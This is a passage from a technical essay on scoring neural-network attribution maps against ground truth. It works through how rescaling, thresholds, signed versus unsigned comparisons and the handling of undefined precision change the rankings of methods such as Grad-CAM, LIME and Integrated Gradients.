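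*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests ten ways of merging channels. The network being explained answers questions about rendered scenes, such as what material a tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the sphere's pixels are the ground truth. For each attribution method and each score, the paper reports the result from the best merging rule. This makes the scores optimistic, because someone explaining a real model has no ground truth for picking the rule. It also gives most methods ten attempts and Grad-CAM only one, since Grad-CAM's map has a single channel from the start, though the paper does try Grad-CAM on three different layers.

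In Brandt and colleagues' images, the three-channel ground truth has as many relevant values as the merged one but three times as many values in total, which makes its prevalence one third as high. A map with evenly spread attribution would have one third of the precision, so scores from the two formats aren't directly comparable.

### Putting the values on a common scale

Attribution methods return values on very different scales, and without rescaling, soft recall could exceed 1. The most common remedy is to divide every value in a map by the map's largest absolute value. Tjoa and Guan do this, as do Brandt and colleagues and *Playing the network backward* (2026), which leaves a map of zeros unchanged. The division can change soft recall a lot, but it doesn't affect soft precision because it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

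Suppose ten pixels are relevant, and a map gives each of them an attribution of 1 and all others 0. Precision and recall are both 1. If one of the ten had an attribution of 10 instead, dividing by that largest value would reduce it to 1 and the other nine to 0.1. Precision would stay at 1, but recall would fall to (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19 and F1 to 0.32, although the map still ranks every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that outliers could cause problems for their rescaling.

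Capping extreme values reduces this effect. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) caps attributions at the 99.9th percentile. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so this cap affects about 50 of them and helps little if there are several hundred outliers. Tjoa and Guan also tested a much stricter rule, capping all values at 0.1 and −0.1 after the first division and then rescaling the map. In the example with ten pixels, this would restore a recall of 1, but it also gives a pixel with a tenth of the largest attribution the same value as the pixel with the largest. In their experiment, the scores changed most for AlexNet and VGG, two of the three networks, and did not always improve.

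Zhang and colleagues rescale positive and negative values separately, dividing the positive values by the largest one and the negative values by the absolute value of the most negative one. This prevents a large positive value from shrinking all the negative ones, but it can enlarge noise. For example, if a map has the value 1 on a relevant feature and −0.01 on an irrelevant one, its unsigned precision is 0.99 with a common scale. Separate scales turn −0.01 into −1, which lowers the precision to 0.5.

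Rescaling a map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 is unsuitable for signed maps, because a feature with zero attribution would get a positive value and the strongest counter-evidence would get zero.

### Positive parts, negative parts and the unsigned union

When the ground truth has signs, Zhang and colleagues compute the scores three times. They compare the positive attributions with the positively relevant features, and the negative attributions with the negatively relevant ones. In the third comparison, the unsigned union, they compare the absolute values of the attributions with all relevant features, regardless of sign.

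Here is an example with six features, in which map A is already on a common scale:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map A | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the positive parts, the map has a total attribution of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, of which 1.5 falls on features 1 and 2. The total positive relevance is also 2. Precision and recall are therefore both 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The other comparisons work the same way:

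| Comparison | Attribution on matching features | Total attribution | Total relevance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive parts | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Negative parts | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Unsigned union | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Feature 4 causes much of the difference. It is evidence against the class, but the map shows it as support. In the unsigned union it counts as a partial success. In the signed comparisons the same mistake counts twice, since it lowers the precision of the positive parts and the recall of the negative parts. An evaluator who reports only the unsigned F1 of 0.71 would miss that the map finds just a quarter of the negative relevance. (If a map has no negative values at all, its negative precision is 0/0, and the evaluator has to decide what to report.)

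Zhang and colleagues treat an F1 of at least 0.5 as a pass. Map A passes for the positive parts and the union but fails for the negative parts. If the two signs are scaled separately, its values of −0.5 become −1, the recall and F1 of the negative parts both rise to 0.5, and the map passes for those parts too. The pass mark is also lenient. In the colour counter's images, about half the pixels in each patch are background, so a map that fills in the winning colour's patch evenly has a positive precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is about 0.67, although about half of its attribution is on irrelevant pixels.

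### Cutting the map at a threshold

The alternative to soft scores is to mark every feature whose attribution reaches a threshold and count how many of them are relevant. A threshold of 0.5 on map A's absolute values marks five features, four of which are relevant, so precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves only feature 1, and F1 falls to 0.40.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured how much the threshold matters on 500 photographs of skin lesions. The score was intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the marked area and the lesion divided by the number in at least one of them. Since nobody knows which pixels the classifier used, the results are weak evidence of which method is most accurate, but they show how a threshold can change a ranking. XRAI, in the table, adds up Integrated Gradients over whole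 regions.

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM beats LIME at a threshold of 0.3 but clearly loses to it at 0.7, where LIME also overtakes XRAI. LIME's score stays constant, as it would for a map with only two different values. Still, plain Integrated Gradients comes last of the seven methods at each of these thresholds, so the ranking isn't arbitrary.

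Aksoy recommends plotting the score against thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and using the area under the curve. This removes the need to pick one threshold, but the range is only 0.9 wide, so a perfect map gets 0.9. For the same reason, LIME's area is exactly 10% below its score, which is the same at every threshold. The area still depends on the rescaling. In the outlier example, every threshold above 0.1 marks only one of the ten relevant pixels.

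Tjoa and Guan use 56 sets of thresholds. Their ground truth has two levels, 0.9 for the details that distinguish cell types and 0.4 for the rest of the cell. A pixel is correct only if the map puts it in the right band. Recall was generally low, partly because most methods left the inside of the cells unmarked. The low recall is weak evidence against the methods, because the researchers set the levels by human judgement and the networks may not have used the inside of the cells.

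For each image, they report the average over the thresholds, the best precision and the best recall. The two best values can come from different thresholds. For example, a threshold that marks every pixel gives a recall of 1, and one that marks a single correct pixel gives a precision of 1, so both best values can be 1 even if no threshold produces a good map.

The ground truth may need a threshold as well. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) define recall for linear models with one threshold for the weights and another for the attributions. Suppose the weights are 3, 0.5 and 0.01, and the attributions equal them exactly. If weights above 0.1 count as relevant but only attributions of at least 1 count as marked, recall is ½ because the thresholds differ.

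Soft scores avoid these choices but are sensitive to large numbers of small values. If a map gives 100 relevant pixels an attribution of 1 each and 900 irrelevant pixels 0.05 each, the small values add up to 45. Soft precision is then 100 / 145 = 0.69, while any threshold between 0.05 and 1 gives a precision of 1. The thresholded score is more useful to someone who looks only at the brightest areas of a heatmap, and the soft score is more useful to someone who adds up attributions over regions.

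### Scores based on rank, mass and overlap

Top-k precision takes the $k$ features with the highest attributions and measures the share that is relevant, so it depends only on the order of the attributions. If $h$ of these features are relevant and the ground truth has $m$ relevant features, precision is $h/k$ and recall is $h/m$. When $k = m$, as in the backdoor test, precision, recall and F1 are equal. Arras and colleagues call this version relevance rank accuracy. The pointing game is the case $k = 1$, which checks only whether the feature with the highest attribution is relevant.

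Rescaling or a single outlier can't distort the order, but ties can leave it ambiguous. In map A, four features share second place with an absolute value of 0.5, and only three of them fit into the top four. Relevance rank accuracy is 1 if the software leaves out feature 6, which is irrelevant, and 0.75 otherwise. The same problem occurs among zeros when a map has fewer non-zero values than there are relevant features. *Playing the network backward* settles ties in the pointing game generously, counting a hit if any tied pixel is inside the object.

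Relevance mass accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, is the share of a non-negative map's total attribution that lies on relevant features. For a binary ground truth, it equals soft precision. It doesn't penalise low recall, so a map that highlights only one relevant pixel scores 1. This is an advantage when the model may use only part of the marked region, such as an object's outline. Arras and colleagues criticise intersection over union because it favours maps that cover the whole object. The same objection applies to recall and F1 when the ground truth comes from planted objects, but not when the designers know that the model uses every marked pixel.

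For a single input, intersection over union equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it contains the same information as F1. The earlier map, with 60 true positives, 20 false positives and 40 misses, has an F1 of 0.67 and an intersection over union of 60 / 120 = 0.5.

Average precision considers all thresholds. The evaluator goes down the ranking, notes the precision each time a relevant feature appears, and averages these values. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use a close relative, the area under the curve of precision against recall, with every distinct attribution value as a threshold. A random ranking scores about as high as the prevalence, so they subtract this baseline:

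$$\text{corrected area} = \frac{\text{area} - \text{prevalence}}{1 - \text{prevalence}}$$

In some of the datasets, the relevant pattern takes up 20% of the time series for one class and 40% for the other. An area of 0.6 becomes 0.5 for the first class and 0.33 for the second.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average at any prevalence. But AUROC can be high for a poor ranking when few features are relevant. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, and a map ranks 40 irrelevant ones above all of them. AUROC is 0.96, because the relevant features still rank above the other 950. Average precision is 0.12, which better describes what a user would find at the top of the list.

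| Score | Map A, absolute values | Preferable when |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.75 or 1 | The methods' amounts aren't comparable |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.83 | The model may use only part of the marked region |
| Intersection over union | 0.80 at threshold 0.5, 0.25 at 0.6 | Users will see a map of marked and unmarked features |
| Average precision | 0.85 | Few features are relevant and their order matters |
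| AUROC | 0.81 | Prevalence varies but relevant features aren't rare |

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides code for most of these scores and a generator for artificial time series. A rank-based score is worth computing alongside the soft ones. In the outlier example, soft recall is 0.19 but average precision is 1, so the problem is the scale of the values, not their order.

### Compactness and completeness

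The soft formulas assume that all relevant features are equally relevant. If the ground truth is (1, 0.5), a map with exactly these values has a precision, recall and F1 of only 0.83. A map with the values (1, 1), which doubles the second feature's relevance, has a higher F1 of 0.86. Brandt and colleagues' ground truth contains different amounts of relevance, so they use two other scores. Both are computed from the error in each feature's amount, $e_j = \big||a_j| - |g_j|\big|$.

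Completeness is 1 minus the average error over the $m$ relevant features:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g_j \neq 0} e_j$$

Compactness resembles precision. Each relevant feature that the map marks adds $1 - e_j$ to the correct amount $T$, and each irrelevant feature that it marks adds its error to the false amount $F$:

$$\text{compactness} = \frac{T}{T + F}, \qquad T = \sum_{g_j \neq 0,\ a_j \neq 0} (1 - e_j), \qquad F = \sum_{g_j = 0,\ a_j \neq 0} e_j$$

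If all relevant features have an amount of 1, as in the example with map A, these formulas reduce to soft recall and soft precision, and the scores are again 0.63 and 0.83. With different amounts, completeness no longer behaves like recall. Here are four maps for the ground truth (1, 0.5):

| Map | Share of relevant features marked | Soft recall | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
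| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Doubling the second feature's relevance lowers completeness as much as missing the feature altogether, because the error is 0.5 either way. An empty map still gets 0.25, and can score high if most relevant features have small amounts of relevance. Completeness therefore measures how close the amounts are, not how many relevant features the method found.

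Compactness depends on the amounts too, but only if the map marks something irrelevant. Otherwise $F$ is 0 and compactness is 1, even if the map greatly overstates a relevant feature. Its main advantage over a simple count is that small false attributions lower it only a little. In Brandt and colleagues' test, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a precision of only 0.20 when they made the maps and the ground truth binary. Its compactness was 0.60, which suggests that many of its false attributions were small.

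Brandt and colleagues also compute both scores separately for positive and negative relevance. For these scores, they calculate the error from signed values and cap it at 1, so a wrong sign is penalized more than in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Feature 4 in map A has an error of 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1. The compactness of the positive parts is therefore 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6, compared with a soft precision of 0.75.

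Their summary score, correctness, is the ordinary average of compactness and completeness. Unlike F1, which is a harmonic mean, it can be well above zero when one of the two values is close to zero. A map with a completeness of 1 and a compactness of 0.02 has a correctness of 0.51, while the harmonic mean would be 0.04.

### Averaging over inputs

An evaluator can compute F1 for each input and average the results, or average precision and recall first and compute F1 from the averages. The two results can differ widely. Suppose the map for one image has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and the map for another has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. F1 is 0.18 for both images, so the mean F1 is 0.18. But the mean precision and the mean recall are both 0.55, so the F1 computed from them is also 0.55.

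F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall is never lower than the mean of the per-input F1 scores. For Grad-CAM, Brandt and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.04 and a mean recall of 0.82, which give an F1 of about 0.08, but they report an F1 of 0.03. Averaging the per-input scores is better because it shows how good a typical single explanation is.

Averaging can also make F1 and intersection over union rank two methods differently, although they always give the same ranking on a single input. If one method has an F1 of 0.5 on each of two images and another has 0.95 on one and 0 on the other, the first has the higher mean F1 (0.50 against 0.48) but the lower mean intersection over union (0.33 against 0.45).

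Some evaluators may prefer to count the pixels of all images together. Images with many relevant pixels then dominate the score. If a method finds all 1,000 relevant pixels in one image and none of the 10 in another, its recall is 0.99 for the combined pixels but 0.5 when averaged by image.

If an input has no relevant features, recall is 0/0. Brandt and colleagues set completeness to 1 in this case, and compactness to 1 if the map is also empty. Aksoy sets intersection over union to 1 when both the marked area and the ground truth are empty. Tjoa and Guan add a tiny number to the denominators, which turns 0/0 into 0. One of their ten classes consists of images without a cell, where an empty map would be correct but gets a precision and recall of 0. If the averages include these images, as their procedure implies, even a perfect method couldn't score much above 0.9. It is safer to leave such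 inputs out of precision and recall and to report separately how much attribution the method gives them.

An empty map for an input that does have relevant features is a failure, and its recall is 0. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM sometimes returned only zeros, and they excluded those cases. If this happened for 10% of the inputs and the mean score on the rest were 0.80, counting the failures as 0 would lower the mean to 0.72. Excluding them from one method's average also means that the methods are compared on different sets of inputs.

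A single average may also hide differences between classes. Baer and colleagues inserted a pattern into noisy time series and made it stronger or longer for one of the two classes. In seven of their eight datasets, attributions located the pattern better for that class, although the networks classified both classes well in nearly every case. The researchers had corrected the scores for prevalence, so the longer patterns' higher baseline doesn't explain the difference. Evaluators should report the scores for each class next to the overall mean.

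## How methods without negative relevances distort the scores

If an attribution map has no negative values but the ground truth contains counter-evidence, the map's negative recall is 0 and its negative precision is 0/0. The effect on the method's score depends on why the map has no negative values and on what the evaluator substitutes for 0/0. Under one published rule, having no negative values is even an advantage.

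### How the negative values go missing

Grad-CAM computes negative values, but its final ReLU sets them to 0, as happened to the cell with a value of −0.2 in the earlier example. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how this step affects Grad-CAM's ability to locate objects in ImageNet photographs. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Cai calls the ReLU a heuristic and argues that the map before the ReLU is the original explanation, since some areas may really count against the prediction.

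An evaluator can recover the deleted values from the second map that Selvaraju and colleagues compute, which uses gradients with flipped signs. This map has the value 0.2 in that cell. It contains exactly the values the ReLU removed, with their signs flipped, so subtracting it from the first map gives the signed Grad-CAM map. Some signs are still missing because the feature maps have normally passed through another ReLU inside the network. Fanale describes a variant that uses the feature maps from before that ReLU.

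Grad-CAM's final ReLU occasionally removes every relevance value. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM produced no map for a few samples because the feature maps had negative weights. Positive precision is also 0/0 for such inputs.

Methods based on absolute or squared gradients discard only the sign of each value. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison for this reason.

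A method that squares gradients can still produce negative attributions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that uses squared gradients to divide the change in the model's output at each step along the path among the features. Every feature's share has the same sign as that change, so if the output rises along the whole path, a feature that held it back still gets a positive value. Evaluators therefore need to know what a method's negative values mean, not just whether it produces any.

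Mask-based methods never compute a sign. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes a search for the smallest part of an image that keeps the model's output above a chosen level. Counter-evidence stays outside the mask because including it would lower the output. Irrelevant pixels mostly stay outside too, because they would use up area without raising the output. Both get 0, so they look the same in the mask. The information bottleneck method (IBA) adds noise to activations inside the network to remove as much information as it can without changing the prediction. Sarpong and Commey explain that the attribution comes from the amount of noise at each position, which can't be negative.

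RISE also obscures the sign, but less obviously. The hypothetical classifier with two classes gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.73 when both animals are visible, 0.88 with only the cat, 0.27 with only the dog and 0.50 with neither. Suppose RISE hides each animal half the time. The cat's attribution is the average probability when the cat is visible, (0.73 + 0.88) / 2 ≈ 0.81, and the dog's is (0.73 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.50. The dog gets a positive value although it lowers the probability. A feature with no effect would get 0.60, the average of all four probabilities. Counter-evidence therefore appears as a value below 0.60, but the soft scores count every value above 0 as support. This is probably why the RISE maps of Brandt and colleagues seemed offset, which they could not explain.

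Users also delete negative values themselves. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) starts from signed attributions that add up to the similarity between a sentence and an image. It sets the negative ones to zero, partly because the field generally considers them unreliable and partly because the study needed a probability distribution over the image. The researchers also tried rescaling rules that kept the negative information, but these were worse at predicting where people look. Better prediction is a good reason to delete the negative values in a study of gaze, but it doesn't show that they misrepresented the model.

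Even a single evaluation can treat the same attribution map in two ways. *DeltaTrace* (2026) presents a method that gives signed attributions to tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. One of its quality scores uses the signed values, and another uses only their positive part.

### Deleted signs and absolute values lead to different scores

A perfect signed map for the six-feature example equals the ground truth, (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0). An evaluator who sets its negative values to zero gets a different result from one who takes absolute values:

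| Map | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Unsigned F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative values set to 0: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Absolute values: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

Neither unsigned scoring nor scoring only the positive parts treats all non-negative methods equally. Unsigned scoring is fair to saliency maps but not to Grad-CAM, and the reverse is true when only the positive parts are scored.

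The highest possible unsigned F1 for a map without its negative values depends on the share of the total relevance that is positive. If that share is $s$, recall can't exceed $s$, so F1 can't exceed $2s/(1+s)$. If the four patches in the colour counter's images are about the same size, the winning colour has little more than a quarter of the relevant pixels, and the limit is about 0.4. Even a method that found all the positive relevance and nothing else would then fail the unsigned test, where the pass mark is 0.5.

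The damage is greater if a method removes the signs before it adds up the feature maps. In the Grad-CAM example, the weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −0.4. One cell has the values 2 and 1 in the two feature maps, and the other has the values 2 and 3:

| Treatment of the weights | Cell with values 2 and 1 | Cell with values 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs, apply ReLU to the sum | 0.6 | 0 |
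| Set negative weights to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Use absolute weights | 1.4 | 2.2 |

With absolute weights, the cell that counts against "tiger cat" gets the higher attribution. Such a map has errors in its positive part too, and scoring only that part doesn't remove them.

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested this on VGG-16 by comparing each photograph's map for the class with the highest output to its map for the class with the lowest output. These maps should differ, and for standard Grad-CAM the average correlation between them was 0.03. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers took absolute values before the sum. Grad-CAM++, a variant that applies a ReLU to the gradients before the sum, had a correlation of 0.37. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, reached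 0.99, compared with 0.44 for ordinary gradients. Many of these maps outline whatever stands out in the picture, regardless of the class they are supposed to explain.

Tests of object location can miss this problem. When Selvaraju and colleagues used absolute gradients in Grad-CAM, the location error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. They point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so a map that highlights the wrong class's object rarely loses points. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) supports its use of positive gradients with an experiment in which a version using all gradients did worse than Grad-CAM. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that generate text about images, also reports more accurate location when a ReLU is applied to the gradients. On LLaVA, intersection over union rose from 24.54 to 33.05, but on two other models by only 0.65 and 2 points.

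Keeping negative values can also make a map better at locating objects. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* also tests a signed variant of its method, in which contributions with opposite signs cancel along the path, mostly in the background. The signed variant had the better intersection over union on every network tested.

### What to do with 0/0

Let map B be (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0). It has positive values for both supporting features and one irrelevant feature, and no negative values. Map A is the signed map from the previous section, (1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), where feature 4 has the wrong sign.

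| Comparison | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive parts | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Negative parts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsigned union | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

B is better on the positive parts and worse on the other two comparisons. Its negative F1 is 0 even though its negative precision is undefined, because F1 can be computed without precision. If $M$ is the attribution on matching features, $T$ the total attribution and $G$ the total relevance, then

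$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{T + G}$$

For B's negative parts this is 0 / (0 + 2) = 0. The formula is undefined (0 / 0) only if the ground truth has no counter-evidence either.

An evaluator who reports precision, or averages it with recall, has to choose a value for 0/0. There is some logic in setting it to 1, because the map contains no incorrect negative attributions, and in setting it to 0, because the map contains no correct ones either. Leaving it undefined is most accurate, but then the evaluator has to decide how to handle the missing value when averaging.

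The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the score for each sign is the ordinary mean of precision and recall, and the combined score is the mean over the two signs. A gets 0.75 on positive and 0.375 on negative evidence, or 0.56 combined. B gets 0.90 on positive evidence, and the rest depends on the convention:

| Treatment of B's negative precision | B on negative evidence | B combined | A combined |
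|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Set to 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Undefined, only recall counts | 0 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Undefined, negative evidence left out | None | 0.90 | 0.56 |

If precision counts as 1 when a method assigns no negative relevances, B scores higher than A on negative evidence, although A found some of it and B found none. B also scores higher in the combined comparison. If the evaluator averages the positive and negative F1 instead, A stays ahead, 0.54 to 0.44.

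Undefined values can also distort averages over many inputs. Suppose a method returns negative values for only 5 of 100 images, and 90% of those values are correct. If the software skips undefined values, the method's mean negative precision is 0.90, higher than the 0.60 of a method that returns negative values for all 100 images and gets 60% of them right.

The convention of 1 is reasonable for inputs that contain no counter-evidence, because an empty negative part is then correct. But it also gives a score of 1 when the input contains counter-evidence and the method marks none of it.

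### The effect in a published benchmark

Brandt and colleagues set compactness, which resembles precision, to 1 for negative evidence if the map has no negative values. They average compactness with completeness, which measures how close the amounts are, to get negative correctness. The signed total is the mean of positive and negative correctness.

| Method | Negative compactness | Negative completeness | Negative correctness | Signed total |
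|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Saliency maps | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

KernelSHAP has a higher correctness than Grad-CAM on positive evidence (0.43 against 0.33). But Grad-CAM scores higher on negative evidence, and therefore on the signed total (0.46 against 0.44). If empty compactness counted as 0, Grad-CAM's negative correctness would fall to about 0.10 and its signed total to about 0.21, far below KernelSHAP's.

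KernelSHAP's low precision score is justified here, since its compactness of 0.24 means that most of its negative attribution was false. But the three non-negative methods in the table all score higher than both KernelSHAP and LIME on negative evidence without identifying any. Integrated Gradients has the same compactness as Grad-CAM, and only its completeness of 0.93 shows that its compactness score reflects negative evidence it found.

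At most about 2% of these images can have lacked negative relevance, because completeness is 1 for any such image and RISE's average completeness is 0.02. The usual defence of the convention, that there may have been nothing to find, therefore hardly applies here.

Completeness adds to the distortion because even a blank map can score well on it. Any positive value on a pixel with negative relevance increases the error, so no non-negative map can have a higher negative completeness than a blank one. SquareGrad, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input, has a negative completeness of 0.37. A blank map would therefore have a negative completeness of at least 0.37 and a negative correctness of at least 0.68. This is a higher negative correctness than that of KernelSHAP, LIME, guided backpropagation (0.52) and SmoothGrad (0.61), all of which mark some pixels as counter-evidence.

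Brandt and colleagues also provide scores for methods that don't mark counter-evidence as negative or don't mark it at all. On their unsigned correctness score, KernelSHAP gets 0.45 and Grad-CAM gets 0.33. The misleading ranking comes from the signed total, which readers are likely to look at first because it is a single number.

### Should a method lose points for what it doesn't show?

Zhang and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation only on positive relevance, because these methods show only positive contributions by design. All three passed. The limit of about 0.4 on unsigned F1 supports this choice, since even a perfect version of such a method would fail a test on unsigned F1, and we would learn little about the method from that failure. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) similarly argues that the methods in Grad-CAM's family answer different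 questions and that their heatmaps aren't interchangeable. Sarpong and Commey extend this to attribution in general, arguing that when two methods rest on different assumptions, differences between their maps reflect those assumptions rather than the model.

People who read relevance maps may not know whether a method shows only the evidence for a prediction or also the evidence against it. Suppose a classifier calls a skin lesion benign with a probability of 0.55, and the lesion's irregular border was strong evidence against this. Even a perfect map of the supporting evidence would leave the border blank. A doctor could then conclude that the border didn't affect the prediction, when it did and was narrowly outweighed by other evidence.

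Such counter-evidence does occur in practice. Deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output backwards through the network, returns only positive values because it assumes that the input contains no negative evidence. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption didn't hold for their tasks. In a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, hiding the negative evidence raised the output. *Negative Evidence Matters in Interpretable Histology Image Classification* (2022) notes that methods trained to locate regions from image labels alone have mostly relied on positive evidence, and that some suppress the rest.

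The best argument for leaving out negative values is that they are often wrong. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting the sign. A wrong sign can mislead the doctor more than a blank area does, because it presents counter-evidence as support or support as counter-evidence. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in DeepSHAP, which passed their unsigned test but failed on both the positive and the negative parts. However, DeepSHAP faced three tests, while Grad-CAM, which gives no negative values, faced only one. A reader who compared only the number of passes would therefore underrate DeepSHAP.

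It also matters whether a method can represent counter-evidence. Extremal perturbation produces no negative values, so scoring it on them only confirms a limit of its design. Grad-CAM does produce them, so its failure to show counter-evidence is harder to excuse, although the standard map was never meant to show it.

Sometimes negative values are missing because of the target being explained. In the colour counter, a correct map of a logit has no negative values for Grad-CAM's ReLU to remove, so even signed Grad-CAM would get a negative recall of 0 against a ground truth for the probability.

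Whether a score should count the lack of negative relevances against a method depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know if Grad-CAM finds supporting evidence needs only the positive scores. A doctor who wants to know what evidence counted against a diagnosis needs a method that can show it, so a negative recall of 0 is accurate and fair here. A rule that assigns a precision of 1 when there are no negative values and averages it into the total helps neither of them.

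## Choosing metrics for signed and unsigned attributions

An evaluation can test whether an attribution map shows which features matter, which support the output, which oppose it, or how much each contributes. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so the evaluator should decide what to test before choosing the score and the methods to compare.

| Claim | Suitable score | Methods that can enter | What a good score doesn't show |
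|---|---|---|---|
| These features matter | Unsigned F1, or average precision on absolute values | Signed methods, and methods that return magnitudes, such as saliency maps | That the signs are right |
| These features support the output | F1 of the positive parts | Methods whose positive values mean support, including Grad-CAM | That nothing opposed the output |
| These features oppose the output | F1 of the negative parts | Methods whose negative values mean that a feature lowered the output | That the amounts are right |
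| Each feature contributes this much | Mean squared error | Methods whose values are in the units of the output, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | That every sign is right |

Grad-CAM belongs in the first comparison only if the ground truth contains no counter-evidence, because its ReLU leaves such features blank.

### Which features matter

To test the first claim, the evaluator takes absolute values, so that strong counter-evidence counts as relevant. This discards the signs and can lower the score of a correct map if the ground truth lists only supporting features. Suppose a backdoor trigger consists of two pixels with attributions of 0.6 and 0.5, while a pixel of the original object counts against the target class and has an attribution of −0.8. Selecting the two highest raw values finds both trigger pixels, so recall is 1. If the evaluator ranks by absolute value instead,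 the object pixel displaces one of the trigger pixels and recall falls to 0.5.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this choice with their backdoor benchmark on three image datasets. They computed trigger recall once with raw and once with absolute values, and the result depended on the family of methods:

- For Grad-CAM, which they ran without its final ReLU, the choice made little difference. For FullGrad, a related method that also uses the gradients of the network's bias terms, the effect varied between datasets.
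- Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of Grad-CAM refined with gradients did better with absolute values on all three datasets.
- Integrated Gradients and its relatives benefited less from absolute values when the images were darker on average.

The result for gradients makes sense because a gradient's sign shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise the class score, not whether the pixel supports the class. Suppose a model is linear, the gradient is −2, and a trigger pixel is 0.4 darker than the reference. The pixel's contribution is −2 × −0.4 = +0.8, so it supports the class although its gradient is negative. Evaluators should therefore multiply each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, as Integrated Gradients does, before treating negative values as counter-evidence.

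In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues use absolute values for the gradient family and raw values for the other methods. They chose absolute values based on the gradient family's results on the same benchmark, so that family's scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The two sets of scores also measure different things, because absolute values rank features by how much they matter and raw values rank them by how much they support the target class.

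### Which features support or oppose the output

Separate F1 scores for the positive and negative parts are the most direct test of these two claims. Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation and the information bottleneck method can all be compared on the positive parts. RISE needs a correction first, because it gives positive values even to features that have no effect.

Fewer methods qualify for scoring on negative attributions. The method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* doesn't qualify, because its signs follow the change in the output rather than the effect of each feature. DeepSHAP qualifies, although it often gets the signs wrong.

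An evaluator who wants one number for both directions can sort the features into three classes: supporting, neutral and opposing. With a threshold of 0.1, a feature is supporting if its attribution is above 0.1, opposing if it is below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. Applied to the six-feature example, with map A = (1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) and map B = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0), this gives:

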